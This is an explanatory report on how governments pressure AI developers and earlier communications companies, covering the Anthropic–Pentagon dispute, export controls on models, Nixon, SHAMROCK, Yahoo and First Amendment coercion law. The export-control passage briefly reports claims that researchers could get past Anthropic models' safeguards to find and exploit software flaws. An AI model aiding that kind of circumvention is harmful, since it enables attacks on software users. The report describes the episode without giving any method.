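# Government leverage over AI developers: antitrust, defence contracts and the political use of AI outputs

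## What powers does a government have over an AI developer, and how do they become leverage?

Leverage here means a discretionary power over a company that an official can trade for a concession the law does not require. AI developers train large general-purpose AI models and supply them to others. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments buy from these companies, investigate them, review their mergers, license their exports and admit their foreign staff. In most of these dealings, an official can decide for or against the company, and can choose how quickly to act and what terms to set. A developer that stands to gain or lose money from the decision therefore has a reason to consider what else the official wants.

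### What a developer sells and what it needs

An AI developer mostly sells people and businesses access to a model that runs in a data centre, and it can update the model, limit what it will do, or switch it off. Governments are customers too, though their contracts can be small compared with the rest of the developer's business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Rahman (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the contract Anthropic won in July 2025 from the Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) had a ceiling of $200 million. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in the first half of 2026, it would have made up about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

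A developer could usually survive the loss of a government customer, but other things it needs are harder to replace. Training and running models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, plus buildings and electricity, which in turn require land, grid connections and permits. Anthropic has made chip and data-centre commitments that could total about $1 trillion through 2045, and it would have difficulty absorbing a year's delay. It also hires abroad. Rahman counted 219 people approved to work for it on H-1B visas, the temporary US visas for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. A developer also needs competition authorities to allow its mergers and partnerships, and trade officials to let its products cross borders. American officials had controlled exports of AI chips for years before they extended controls to the models themselves in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban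 Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) described that step as a wake-up call for investors. Finally, a developer needs to avoid investigations, which take up executives' time and worry customers even when they lead to no action.

A company must file a registration statement, the S-1, listing the risks to its business before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's S-1, made public in October 2026, comes close to a full list of the ways a government can put pressure on an AI developer. In it, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI policy could bring investigations, selectively applied rules, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. It added that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over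 AI safety*. Lawyers write such lists broadly, to protect the company if shareholders later sue, so the filing is good evidence of which powers a developer fears but not of what any official intends.

### Enforcing, buying and threatening

An agency that sues to stop a merger because it would reduce competition is enforcing the law, and a department that buys from a rival because it prefers the rival's terms is choosing a supplier. Either decision can hurt a developer badly, but neither is a threat. Suppose instead that an official lets a developer know its merger would clear sooner if its chatbot were less critical of the president's tariffs. The merger file may be unchanged, but the official is now offering a lawful decision in exchange for something that has nothing to do with competition.

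Providing something of value and asking for something in return is an ordinary way to govern. Kozel, in *Leverage*, gives the examples of Congress funding the states and a state funding nonprofit organisations. The hard question is how far the request may stray from the programme's purpose. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) addresses this question for spending conditions that require or forbid expression. The US Constitution allows a condition that defines what the government is paying for, but not one that uses the programme to control speech outside it. The article concedes that such lines are "notoriously hard to draw". A military planner who buys a model can reasonably insist that it answer questions about military planning, but a demand about what the same model tells schoolchildren or journalists would be much harder to explain as a term of purchase.

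Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describe coercive leverage as a series of steps. Officials impose or credibly threaten a harm, such as an investigation, a revoked licence or a tariff. They then offer relief in return for concessions such as a policy change, a public statement or a payment, and the result is presented to the public as a voluntary deal. On this account, the company would not have made the concession without the coercion. That is the hardest part to establish from outside, because the company may have had its own reasons to settle.

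In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) made a respectable case that informal threats can work better than formal rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, though he argued that they are much harder to justify once an industry has matured. AI fits the first description well, since a rule that takes three years to write may cover models nobody uses any more. Brito (2014), replying to Wu, was troubled by policy made through threats that no agency could enforce, and pointed out that agencies often turn to informal methods to escape the review that slows formal ones. Wu's argument is strongest when the threat concerns the industry's own risks, and it lends little support to an official who wants flattering answers from a chatbot. Lakier (2026) reads the Supreme Court's decision in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) as forbidding officials to use informal threats to get around the First Amendment.

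### The powers themselves

The table lists the main American powers. Two entries concern the supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets a department exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. Two statutes allow such exclusions, and Duffy compared the protections each gives the supplier in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

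| Power | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or ending a contract | The purchasing department | Days to weeks | Government Accountability Office; Court of Federal Claims |
| Supply-chain risk designation under defence procurement law (Title 10, section 3252) | Defense Department | At once, with no notice to the company | Courts, within very tight limits |
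| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Departments, working through an interagency council | Ordinarily after 30 days' notice and a chance to respond | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Export-control letter to one company | Commerce Department | The same day | Federal courts, on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act order (a 1950 law on priority for national defence orders) | The president, and departments acting for the president | Days to weeks | Federal courts, usually with deference |
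| Merger review | Federal Trade Commission; Justice Department | About 30 days for a first look, often a year for a full inquiry | A federal court, when the agency sues to block the deal |
| Civil investigative demand (a compulsory request for documents or testimony) | Federal Trade Commission; Justice Department | Weeks to answer; the inquiry can last years | A federal court, if the company resists |
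| Visas and work permits | State, Homeland Security and Labor departments | Weeks to months | Courts for some petitions; almost nobody for a visa refused abroad |
| Land, power and building permits | Mostly state and local authorities | Months to years | Mostly state courts |

The powers that take effect fastest also tend to face the weakest court review and to leave the company to bring the lawsuit. An agency must persuade a judge before it can permanently block a merger. An export letter or a section 3252 designation takes effect before any court review, and the company must then challenge it while losing customers. A threat alone is even harder to contest, because American courts generally review an agency's action only once it is final.

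Outright seizure is more extreme than any power in the table. The Constitution lets the government take private property, including company stock, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) sketches how officials might force a developer's shareholders to sell and leave them to dispute the price in court. This remains a thought experiment, but even a small chance of a low price is worth worrying about for a company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

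The export-control letter is the fastest power that officials have used on a leading model. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, anywhere in the world and including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter cited two legal grounds, a power over emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found the use of both novel. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in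 three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress.

Officials did have a security reason. Another company had told them that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern had a factual basis in the public record. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that writes secure code, according to Fortune (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction, and within about three weeks of the first letter the department had lifted the controls altogether, after Anthropic agreed to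 conditions that included proactive work on security problems, according to DW.

This was leverage by the definition above, since officials used a discretionary power to obtain commitments that no statute spelled out. But the one condition just described addressed the same danger that officials had given as their reason for acting. A critic can fairly say that Commerce stretched its authority, but that is different from saying it used a security power to obtain something unrelated to security.

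### Dependence in both directions

Governments also need these companies. Only a few developers make the most capable models, known as frontier models, and a department that has built its work around one developer cannot replace it quickly. Anthropic described itself as the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks, where it had worked since June 2024. In a court filing, it called Claude the Defense Department's most widely deployed frontier model and the only one then in use on classified systems, as the legal scholar Stephanie Pell recounted in Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026).

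That dependence shaped the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 over permitted military uses of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately but gave his own department six months to switch. Before the break, a senior defence official had complained to Axios that untangling Anthropic's tools would be "an enormous pain in the ass". Duffy quotes the remark as evidence of personal acrimony, but it is also plain evidence that the department depended on those tools.

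Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act as well as the designation. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who spoke alongside Pell, called this a contradiction because the technology is either so important that the government must compel its supply or a risk that the government must remove. Officials could answer that a tool the military relies on becomes a risk when its maker can restrict it. Still, the government would also harm itself by removing a supplier whose product it needs.

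How much this protects a developer depends on its rivals. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's talks failed. Duffy observed that if the government broke the terms, OpenAI could enforce them only by walking away, and walking away gives it less leverage when more competitors can do the same work.

### A simple model of a threat

Suppose an official demands a concession that would cost a developer an amount *C*. If the developer refuses, there is a chance *p* that the official carries out the threat, at a loss to the company of *L*. There is then a chance *q* that a court reverses the action, in which case the company recovers a share *r* of the loss. Refusal therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, less the expected recovery of *p* × *L* × *q* × *r*. A company that cares only about expected money concedes when

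*C* < *p* × *L* × (1 − *q* × *r*).

In an invented example, a company would lose $2 billion if an official acted against it. There is an even chance that the official acts (*p* = 0.5). The company would have a 60 per cent chance of winning in court (*q* = 0.6) and would recover half the loss if it won (*r* = 0.5). Its expected loss is $1 billion before accounting for the courts, and the chance of recovery reduces that by 30 per cent (*q* × *r* = 0.3), to $700 million. The company would give up anything that costs less than this, even though it would probably win the lawsuit.

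If victory were certain (*q* = 1), the threshold would fall only from $700 million to $500 million, because half the damage would be permanent. If the chance of winning stayed at 60 per cent but a quick court order saved nine tenths of the loss (*r* = 0.9), the threshold would fall to $460 million, so in this example the company gains more from quick relief than from certain victory. Officials need not act often to have leverage, because a 5 per cent chance of a $20 billion loss yields the same $700 million threshold as an even chance of a $2 billion loss.

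The real values are hard to estimate. According to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, Anthropic argued that the government's campaign against it could cost billions of dollars, but a company asking a court for urgent relief has an incentive to estimate high. The evidence that *r* is well below one is stronger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, abandon them or demand extra contractual protections. A judge can set a designation aside, but that does not bring back a customer who signed with another company in the meantime, and in the usual suit against a federal agency the court cannot award damages for the lost sale. The government's own dependence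 on a model lowers *p*, because a department is less likely to carry out its threat the more it would be hurt by losing the model.

The model leaves out reputation, staff and principle. A developer can gain from refusing if doing so improves its reputation. The Brookings speakers noted that downloads of Claude rose after Anthropic turned the Pentagon down. Staff matter because a few hundred researchers can decide which AI company leads. Most of Anthropic's conflicts have strengthened its standing with the engineers it wants to hire, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. A developer that gave way might lose people, and no court could return them. Both effects could be added to *C* as further losses from conceding, but nobody can estimate them reliably during a week-long ultimatum. Principle is even harder to fit into the formula. Anthropic declared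 that no punishment would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which amounts to setting *C* higher than any penalty, though a company that was only bargaining hard would have reason to say the same.

The formula also covers only a single threat, but a developer will face the same officials, or their successors, for years. A concession that costs $300 million looks worthwhile against a threshold of $700 million. If conceding invites the same demand twice more, the total is $900 million, which is above the threshold, and a company that expects one refusal to end the matter would do better to refuse at the start. That expectation may be wrong, because an official whose contract threat has failed may still have an export licence or a merger to decide.

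## How have governments pressed broadcasters, telephone companies and internet platforms before?

Officials pressed communications companies long before AI developers existed, and the evidence about the older cases is often better because tapes, committee hearings and court files have since become public. Most of the cases here are American and took place under presidents of both parties. In several, a company suspected a political motive but could never prove it.

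### Nixon and the television networks

In 1971 most Americans who watched national television news got it from three networks, ABC, CBS and NBC. President Richard Nixon thought the networks treated him unfairly, and his aides tracked how much airtime went to stories for and against him. His attorney general, John Mitchell, wanted to sue the networks under antitrust law for monopolising prime-time programmes.

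Nixon got Mitchell to hold back the case against the networks, and a recording of his reasons survives. The Columbia Journalism Review's *If Trump White House is meddling in AT&T deal* (2017) quotes the conversation. Nixon told his aide Charles Colson that if threatening the networks would do more for their programming than suing them, the White House should "keep the threat". Colson agreed that a pending case gave them "one hell of a club on an economic issue" that mattered greatly to the networks. Nixon said he was "trying to get something out of the networks", by which he meant gentler coverage. The recording is unusually direct evidence of leverage, because Nixon said both what he wanted and why threatening a suit might work better than pursuing one.

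The Justice Department did sue, in April 1972, and it had a respectable case. The Department of Justice (1972) reported that CBS held an ownership interest in 49 per cent of its prime-time entertainment programmes in 1957 and 73 per cent in 1967. Over the same decade NBC's share rose from 43 to 68 per cent and ABC's from 31 to 86 per cent. The department wanted to stop the networks from showing entertainment they had produced themselves and from taking a financial interest in anyone else's, but it did not seek to restrict news programmes. It had opened its investigation in the 1950s, then paused it while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, held its own inquiry. So Nixon was holding back a case that the department might well have brought under any president.

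CJR's account ends in 1974, when a court dismissed the suits as the Watergate scandal overwhelmed the administration. Judge Kelleher (1978), in *United States v. Nat. Broadcasting Co., Inc*, wrote that the court dismissed them that November because the government had not complied with some of its orders, but allowed the government to refile. Within a month the department, now under President Gerald Ford, had filed the same charges again. The networks argued that the prosecution had an unconstitutional purpose, but lost.

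NBC then agreed to a consent decree, a settlement with continuing obligations that a court enforces. The decree stopped NBC from acquiring resale rights in programmes that other companies made. It also limited NBC's own prime-time productions to two and a half hours a week for ten years, though only once ABC and CBS were under the same limit. NBC was making about one hour a week at the time, and the independent producers who were supposed to benefit complained that NBC had given up virtually nothing. Kelleher observed that the decree restricted a commercial venture and did not dictate the content of any programme. The ABC and CBS judgments followed in 1980, according to a later opinion by Chief Judge Real.

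It is much harder to establish whether the threat softened the news. *Fear in the Air* (Ashmore, 1973) cited a *Los Angeles Times* round-up from January 1973 that described "government-induced tension and chills" among network executives. The executives saw the moves against them by the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and the White House as partly punishment for their news coverage. Yet the networks' earnings had just risen 47.2 per cent in a year, so they were frightened by the prospect of losses rather than by actual damage. For a time, CBS forbade its correspondents to analyse presidential speeches right after they ended, but its chairman, William Paley, later withdrew the rule. Alfred I. duPont-Columbia University's *Moments of Truth* (1975) reprints Paley's statement, along with a memo in which Colson described meeting the heads of the three networks. It is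 plausible that the pressure led to the rule, but this is an inference.

Franklin Roosevelt went after broadcasters' news through their finances before Nixon did. In 1940, angry at hostile newspapers whose owners also held radio stations, Roosevelt sent the FCC's chairman a one-sentence memo asking when he planned to hold a hearing on newspaper ownership of radio. The FCC investigated for nearly four years and then backed off. CJR notes that some of the chairman's own concerns about concentrated ownership were well founded.

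### The fairness doctrine and right-wing radio

In the 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations could also use the fairness doctrine to put pressure on hostile broadcasters, mostly through private complaints. The doctrine was a rule that stations must air contrasting views on controversial issues. Stations had to serve the public interest to keep their FCC licences, and that included obeying the doctrine. By the 1970s the FCC was calling it the "single most important requirement" for renewing a licence, according to the Reagan Library's *Fairness Doctrine*.

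In 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy asked the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther for ideas about the conservative radio commentators who were attacking President Kennedy's policies, according to the historian Paul Matzko's *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio* (Cato Institute, 2020). Their 24-page reply proposed tax audits of the broadcasters, many of whom relied on tax-exempt donations. The Reuthers thought that publicity alone "might scare off a substantial part of the big money". They also proposed using the fairness doctrine to make stations balance their conservative programmes.

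The second idea worked because many small stations made money by selling airtime to commentators. If a commentator attacked the proposed Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in the summer of 1963, Matzko explained at History News Network, the treaty's supporters could demand free time to reply. The station then had to give away airtime it could have sold, and it risked the same loss with every later broadcast, so dropping the commentator was cheaper. Matzko found that the administration also set up front organisations, which passed along money from allied interest groups and made the campaign look like a public movement.

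The evidence of intent is good. Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce, recalled a strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. The conservative site Townhall quotes him, drawing on a book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News. Townhall also puts the free airtime for Democrats at 1,678 hours. Friendly had "little doubt" that the White House approved, but he inferred this from how close the people involved were to the president. Matzko's claim that the campaign drove conservative broadcasters off hundreds of stations is harder to test, since stations drop programmes for many reasons and seldom record why.

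The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fairness doctrine itself in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). The case began with a radio host's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist whom the campaign's organisers had recruited to write against right-wing radio. The FCC kept enforcing the doctrine until the Reagan administration.

### Telegrams, call records and email

Officials wanted broadcasters to change what they said. They mostly wanted telegraph and telephone companies to give them access to other people's messages, and in the longest-running case they got it by offering the companies protection.

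In August 1945 US intelligence officials asked the three main international telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' cables. Company lawyers warned that copying messages in peacetime would be illegal. The executives agreed anyway, provided that the attorney general personally assured them of protection from lawsuits. The operation, Project SHAMROCK, later passed to the National Security Agency and lasted until May 1975.

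The Church Committee (1975), a Senate committee that investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies, took testimony on how companies shared international cables with the NSA. RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the agency most of their international traffic, and it picked out what it wanted. Western Union International sorted its own cables and passed on only those of certain foreign targets, plus everything sent to one country. The companies had understood at the outset that the NSA would keep only the traffic of foreign intelligence targets. But the committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* concluded that the agency had intercepted and passed on the communications of American citizens whose privacy the Constitution ought to have protected.

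The facts of SHAMROCK are well established, but the details of the original bargaining are not. The companies decided from the start to keep no documents, and by 1975 the government's only surviving papers concerned discussions in 1947 and 1949. The Church Committee therefore had to rely on witnesses. *Unlucky SHAMROCK* is a later account of that work by Snider, one of the committee's staff lawyers. The committee had at first decided not to question the NSA in public. When a House subcommittee planned its own public session, Attorney General Edward Levi came to the hearing room in person to ask for a delay. The representatives of RCA and ITT refused to testify without a subpoena. The session went ahead, and within hours the Church Committee reversed its decision and voted to question the NSA in public.

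This was leverage, although nobody is known to have made a threat. Officials had discretion over whether to prosecute, and they used it to obtain something that the companies' own lawyers thought was illegal.

Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA and other agencies denied Qwest work after he refused to hand over customers' calling records. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reported that he made this argument on appeal, after a Denver jury convicted him of insider trading in April 2007. He said that he had expected Qwest to win multibillion-dollar contracts from the NSA, and that the agency asked for the records at a meeting on February 27, 2001. That was more than six months before the September 11 attacks, which officials later gave as the reason for the NSA's wider surveillance.

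Nacchio had an obvious motive for telling this story, since it would explain his optimism about Qwest's earnings. Henson (2007), in *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations*, reported that newly unsealed government papers refuted it. The national-security blog emptywheel, in *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), pointed out that those papers dated from February and that Nacchio had since filed rebuttals. It read the available filings as leaving retaliation unclear, but said nobody seemed to dispute that the NSA had asked Qwest for something the company's general counsel considered illegal. The trial judge had kept the whole defence from the jury. According to Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction*, the lost contracts also looked too small to account for his optimism. The NSA probably did make the request, but the retaliation remains only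 Nacchio's allegation, and much of the evidence that could settle it is classified.

In 2007 the US government demanded information about Yahoo users' emails for the NSA programme known as PRISM. Yahoo refused on the ground that the demand violated the users' constitutional rights, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such cases in secret, ordered it to comply. When Yahoo appealed in 2008, the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014), which drew on unsealed papers. The total would have passed $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for 2008, in the twelfth week. Yahoo began to comply while its appeal was pending, according to The Week's *Yahoo was told to give user data to U.S. government*, and it lost the appeal.

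A judge had already ruled that the law required Yahoo to hand over the data, so the threatened fines were compulsion rather than leverage. But secrecy gave officials an advantage they would not have had in an ordinary lawsuit. Yahoo could not tell its users what it was resisting or ask for their support. ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that the government got the court's permission to show documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to cooperate. The public learned of the threatened fines only in 2014.

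### AT&T's merger and Amazon's contract

In two disputes during Donald Trump's first term, the president was openly hostile to a company involved, but it is not publicly known whether his hostility affected the government's decision. The first concerned AT&T's $85 billion purchase of Time Warner, which owned the news channel CNN. Trump had promised as a candidate to block the deal, and he repeatedly attacked CNN as president. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in November 2017. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in a brief on the case that the department had not taken a merger between non-competitors to trial for 40 years.

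AT&T argued that the government was enforcing the law selectively because of CNN's coverage. It asked for logs of certain communications about the White House's view of the merger, but not for their contents. In 2018, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused the request. He said the companies had "fallen far short" of showing selective enforcement, according to Competition Policy International's *US Judge Blocks AT&T's Request to See White House Call Logs*. StreamTV Insider's *Judge blocks AT&T's attempt to draw White House into Time Warner suit* reports that the Justice Department's lawyer, Craig Conrath, flatly denied any selective enforcement.

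Leon still allowed the merger in June 2018, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. The loss does not show that the suit was political, because the department may have misjudged a novel case. The remedies it was willing to accept do not settle the matter either. One was for AT&T to give up the division that included CNN, which was a conventional way to address the competition problem the department alleged but might also have pleased a president who hated CNN. The best evidence of a political motive, if there was one, would have been in records that AT&T could obtain only by first presenting evidence of such a motive.

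The second dispute was over JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to move much of the Pentagon's computing to a single company's cloud. Amazon was the favourite to win. Trump had often attacked Jeff Bezos, who then ran Amazon and also owned the *Washington Post*. In October 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, alleging that Trump had interfered.

In April 2020, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, published its *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement*. The staff who evaluated the bids told investigators that Trump's public comments had not influenced them, directly or indirectly. Courthouse News reported that former Defense Secretary James Mattis and other senior officials did not recall discussing the contract, Amazon or Bezos with Trump. According to a passage that Breaking Defense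 (2020) quoted, the White House did not know who most of the evaluators were, and no senior official who might have spoken to the White House had pressured them.

But the inspector general could not finish the inquiry, because Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about possible conversations with the White House, citing a privilege that protects presidential communications. As quoted by Computer Weekly, the inspector general could not establish "the full extent or nature" of any such contacts. The findings largely clear the people who scored the bids, but provide much less evidence about the officials above them, who could have affected the contract's terms or timing without speaking to an evaluator. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later split its replacement among four companies, including Amazon and Microsoft.

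### The FCC and ABC, 2025 and 2026

Officials spoke much more openly in Trump's second term. In September 2025 the comedian Jimmy Kimmel commented on ABC about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, responded that companies could deal with Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", which ABC (2026) later quoted in its complaint against the agency. Two owners of local stations, Nexstar and Sinclair, dropped Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for six days. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a large merger at the time. ABC may have acted because of Carr's remark, but it could also have been trying to calm its affiliates and advertisers.

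The pressure returned in 2026. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), from an advocacy group that opposes Carr's actions, gives the dates. On April 23 Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of "an expectant widow", and two days later an armed man tried to enter a dinner the president was attending. Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal on April 27. On April 28 the FCC ordered all eight stations ABC owns to apply for licence renewal by May 28, at least two years early. In July Carr said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by the president.

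Carr gave a different reason for the order. He said Disney, ABC's owner, had broken rules against discrimination through its diversity programmes and had "created racially segregated spaces", according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC's Carr Says ABC License Review Tied to Discrimination* (2026). The FCC does enforce rules against employment discrimination, and it was already investigating Disney. Carr also argued that broadcasters owe a public service because they use valuable public airwaves free, a principle that has been the basis of American broadcasting law for about a century.

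ABC sued in August. The FCC replied that only a federal appeals court could review its orders (Shridhar, 2026, *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*). On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan refused to dismiss the case and halted the early review. She found that ABC and Disney were likely to prove retaliation (punishment for protected speech), writing, "This is not a close case" (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). Her order is preliminary and does not finally decide whether the FCC broke the law. The FCC called it wrong on the facts and the law. ABC still obtained far more than AT&T or Amazon did, partly because AliKhan could rely on officials' public statements and on an FCC order that came a day after the president's demand.

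ABC had made concessions before it sued. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $15 million towards Trump's presidential library to settle a defamation suit, and in September 2025 it suspended Kimmel. Its troubles with the administration continued after both. This fits the earlier point that a concession may invite another demand, though nobody can know how officials would have treated a network that fought from the start.

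### VKontakte and the change of owner

These American companies could at least go to court, though Yahoo had to do so in secret. Pavel Durov, who founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, had far less protection. During the election protests of December 2011, Russia's security service, the FSB, told the company to close opposition groups, and Durov publicly refused. In April 2013 an investment fund bought 48 per cent of the company from his co-founders, and that month police searched its offices over a traffic incident. In December 2013 the FSB demanded personal data about the organisers of groups supporting the protests in Kyiv, and Durov refused again. He sold his stake and lost his job as chief executive in April 2014, then left Russia. By that autumn a company controlled by Alisher Usmanov, a billionaire on good terms with the Kremlin, owned all of VKontakte.

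Durov published copies of FSB orders, which are good evidence of what the agency demanded. His claim that he lost the company because he refused rests on his own account and on the order of events. The fund also had a commercial dispute with him, and accused him of using VKontakte's resources to build his messaging service, Telegram. A government gains more from getting a friendly owner into place than from any single concession, because it no longer needs to win each new argument with the founder. No independent court examined whether the Russian state had arranged such a change at VKontakte.

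### What recurs, and how an AI developer differs

In most of these cases officials could point to a legitimate reason for what they did. The networks had come to own most of their prime-time programmes, for example, and the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine. A sound legal case is thus weak evidence that the motive was proper. The best proof of an improper motive came from records that officials had made for their own use, such as Nixon's tapes and the Reuthers' memorandum, or from officials who announced what they wanted. AT&T and Amazon had neither kind of proof, and the government withheld the records that might have settled the matter.

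Officials also gained leverage by leaving cases undecided. Nixon preferred threatening a suit to filing one. A licence review that lasts for years gives the FCC similar leverage, since the station has to behave well throughout and has no final decision to appeal.

The known cases are a skewed sample because they tend to involve a company that resisted, a careless official or a lucky investigation. SHAMROCK lasted for thirty years because the government and the companies both wanted it kept quiet, and other such bargains may never become public. ABC's and AT&T's successes in court therefore do not show that pressure usually fails.

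An AI developer has one advantage over a broadcaster, which is that it has no broadcasting licence to renew. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Red Lion*, that a licence gives nobody an exclusive right to the airwaves, is also hard to apply to a company that doesn't use them. But an AI developer combines roles that used to belong to separate companies. It informs the public, as a broadcaster does, by answering people's questions. It may also hold records of private conversations, as a telephone company does, and sell to the Pentagon. A developer that wants a defence contract might therefore face a request for user data.

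The concession could also be much harder to see. Millions of people knew within a day that ABC had taken Kimmel off the air. An AI model answers one person at a time, and its answers vary even when nobody has interfered, so a user is unlikely to notice that the developer has changed how the model discusses an election. The change would also reach every user at once, whereas the campaign against right-wing radio had to pressure station owners one by one. Outside researchers can put the same questions to a model every week and compare the answers, a check that nobody had on SHAMROCK, but this works only for models that the public can use.

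Finally, officials who cannot sway a developer directly may find one of its partners easier to persuade. ABC depended on station owners such as Nexstar, which had its own business before the FCC. Developers similarly depend on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to supply computing power and sell their models, and these companies have their own government contracts and antitrust cases.

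## When does government pressure on a company become unlawful?

The First Amendment lets American officials try to persuade a company to stop saying or carrying something, but not coerce it. Officials need to be able to persuade, because criticising companies and asking them for help is part of governing. Most of the law on where persuasion becomes coercion comes from cases in which officials pressured an intermediary, such as a book distributor or a payment company, to silence someone else.

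### Persuasion and coercion

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had violated the First Amendment by pressuring distributors to withdraw books. The state had set up the commission in the 1950s to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission could not ban a book or fine anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it objected to, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer usually called soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler pulled the listed paperbacks from the shops, and four publishers sued. The wholesaler could legally have ignored the letters, but the Court did not regard his compliance as voluntary. It called the commission's methods "informal sanctions", in a passage that the Goldwater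 Institute (2024) quoted in a brief for a later case.

An official can coerce a company without having the power to punish it. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site that he blamed for sex trafficking. He mentioned the federal money-laundering law, and both companies cut Backpage off within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. Visa had told the court that it never felt threatened, but Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight because a Visa executive was unlikely to admit being afraid of a sheriff. Dart's concern about trafficking was serious, and in 2018 federal authorities seized the site through criminal proceedings, the kind of process his letter had bypassed.

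The Supreme Court considered this question again in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she issued letters encouraging those companies to consider the reputational risk of dealing with gun-rights groups, according to FindLaw. The National Rifle Association (NRA) also alleged that she had met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Sotomayor (2024) wrote for a unanimous Court that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Some of the insurance policies broke New York law, and Vullo could enforce that law, but she could not offer an insurer leniency in exchange for help punishing the NRA's advocacy.

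To tell persuasion from coercion, several appeals courts weigh four factors, which the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, lists as follows:

1. the official's word choice and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority over the target;
3. whether the target perceived a threat;
4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

An official's authority over a company counts for a lot in deciding whether pressure is unlawful, though no single factor is decisive. A polite letter from an official reviewing the company's merger may be more coercive than an angry speech by a senator who has no say in the merger.

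### Proving who caused what

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made these suits much harder for anyone other than the company under pressure. Officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed social media platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. Two Republican-led states and five users sued, and a federal judge ordered many of the officials to stop. The Supreme Court threw out the order without deciding whether the officials had coerced the platforms, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a personal injury that a court could remedy.

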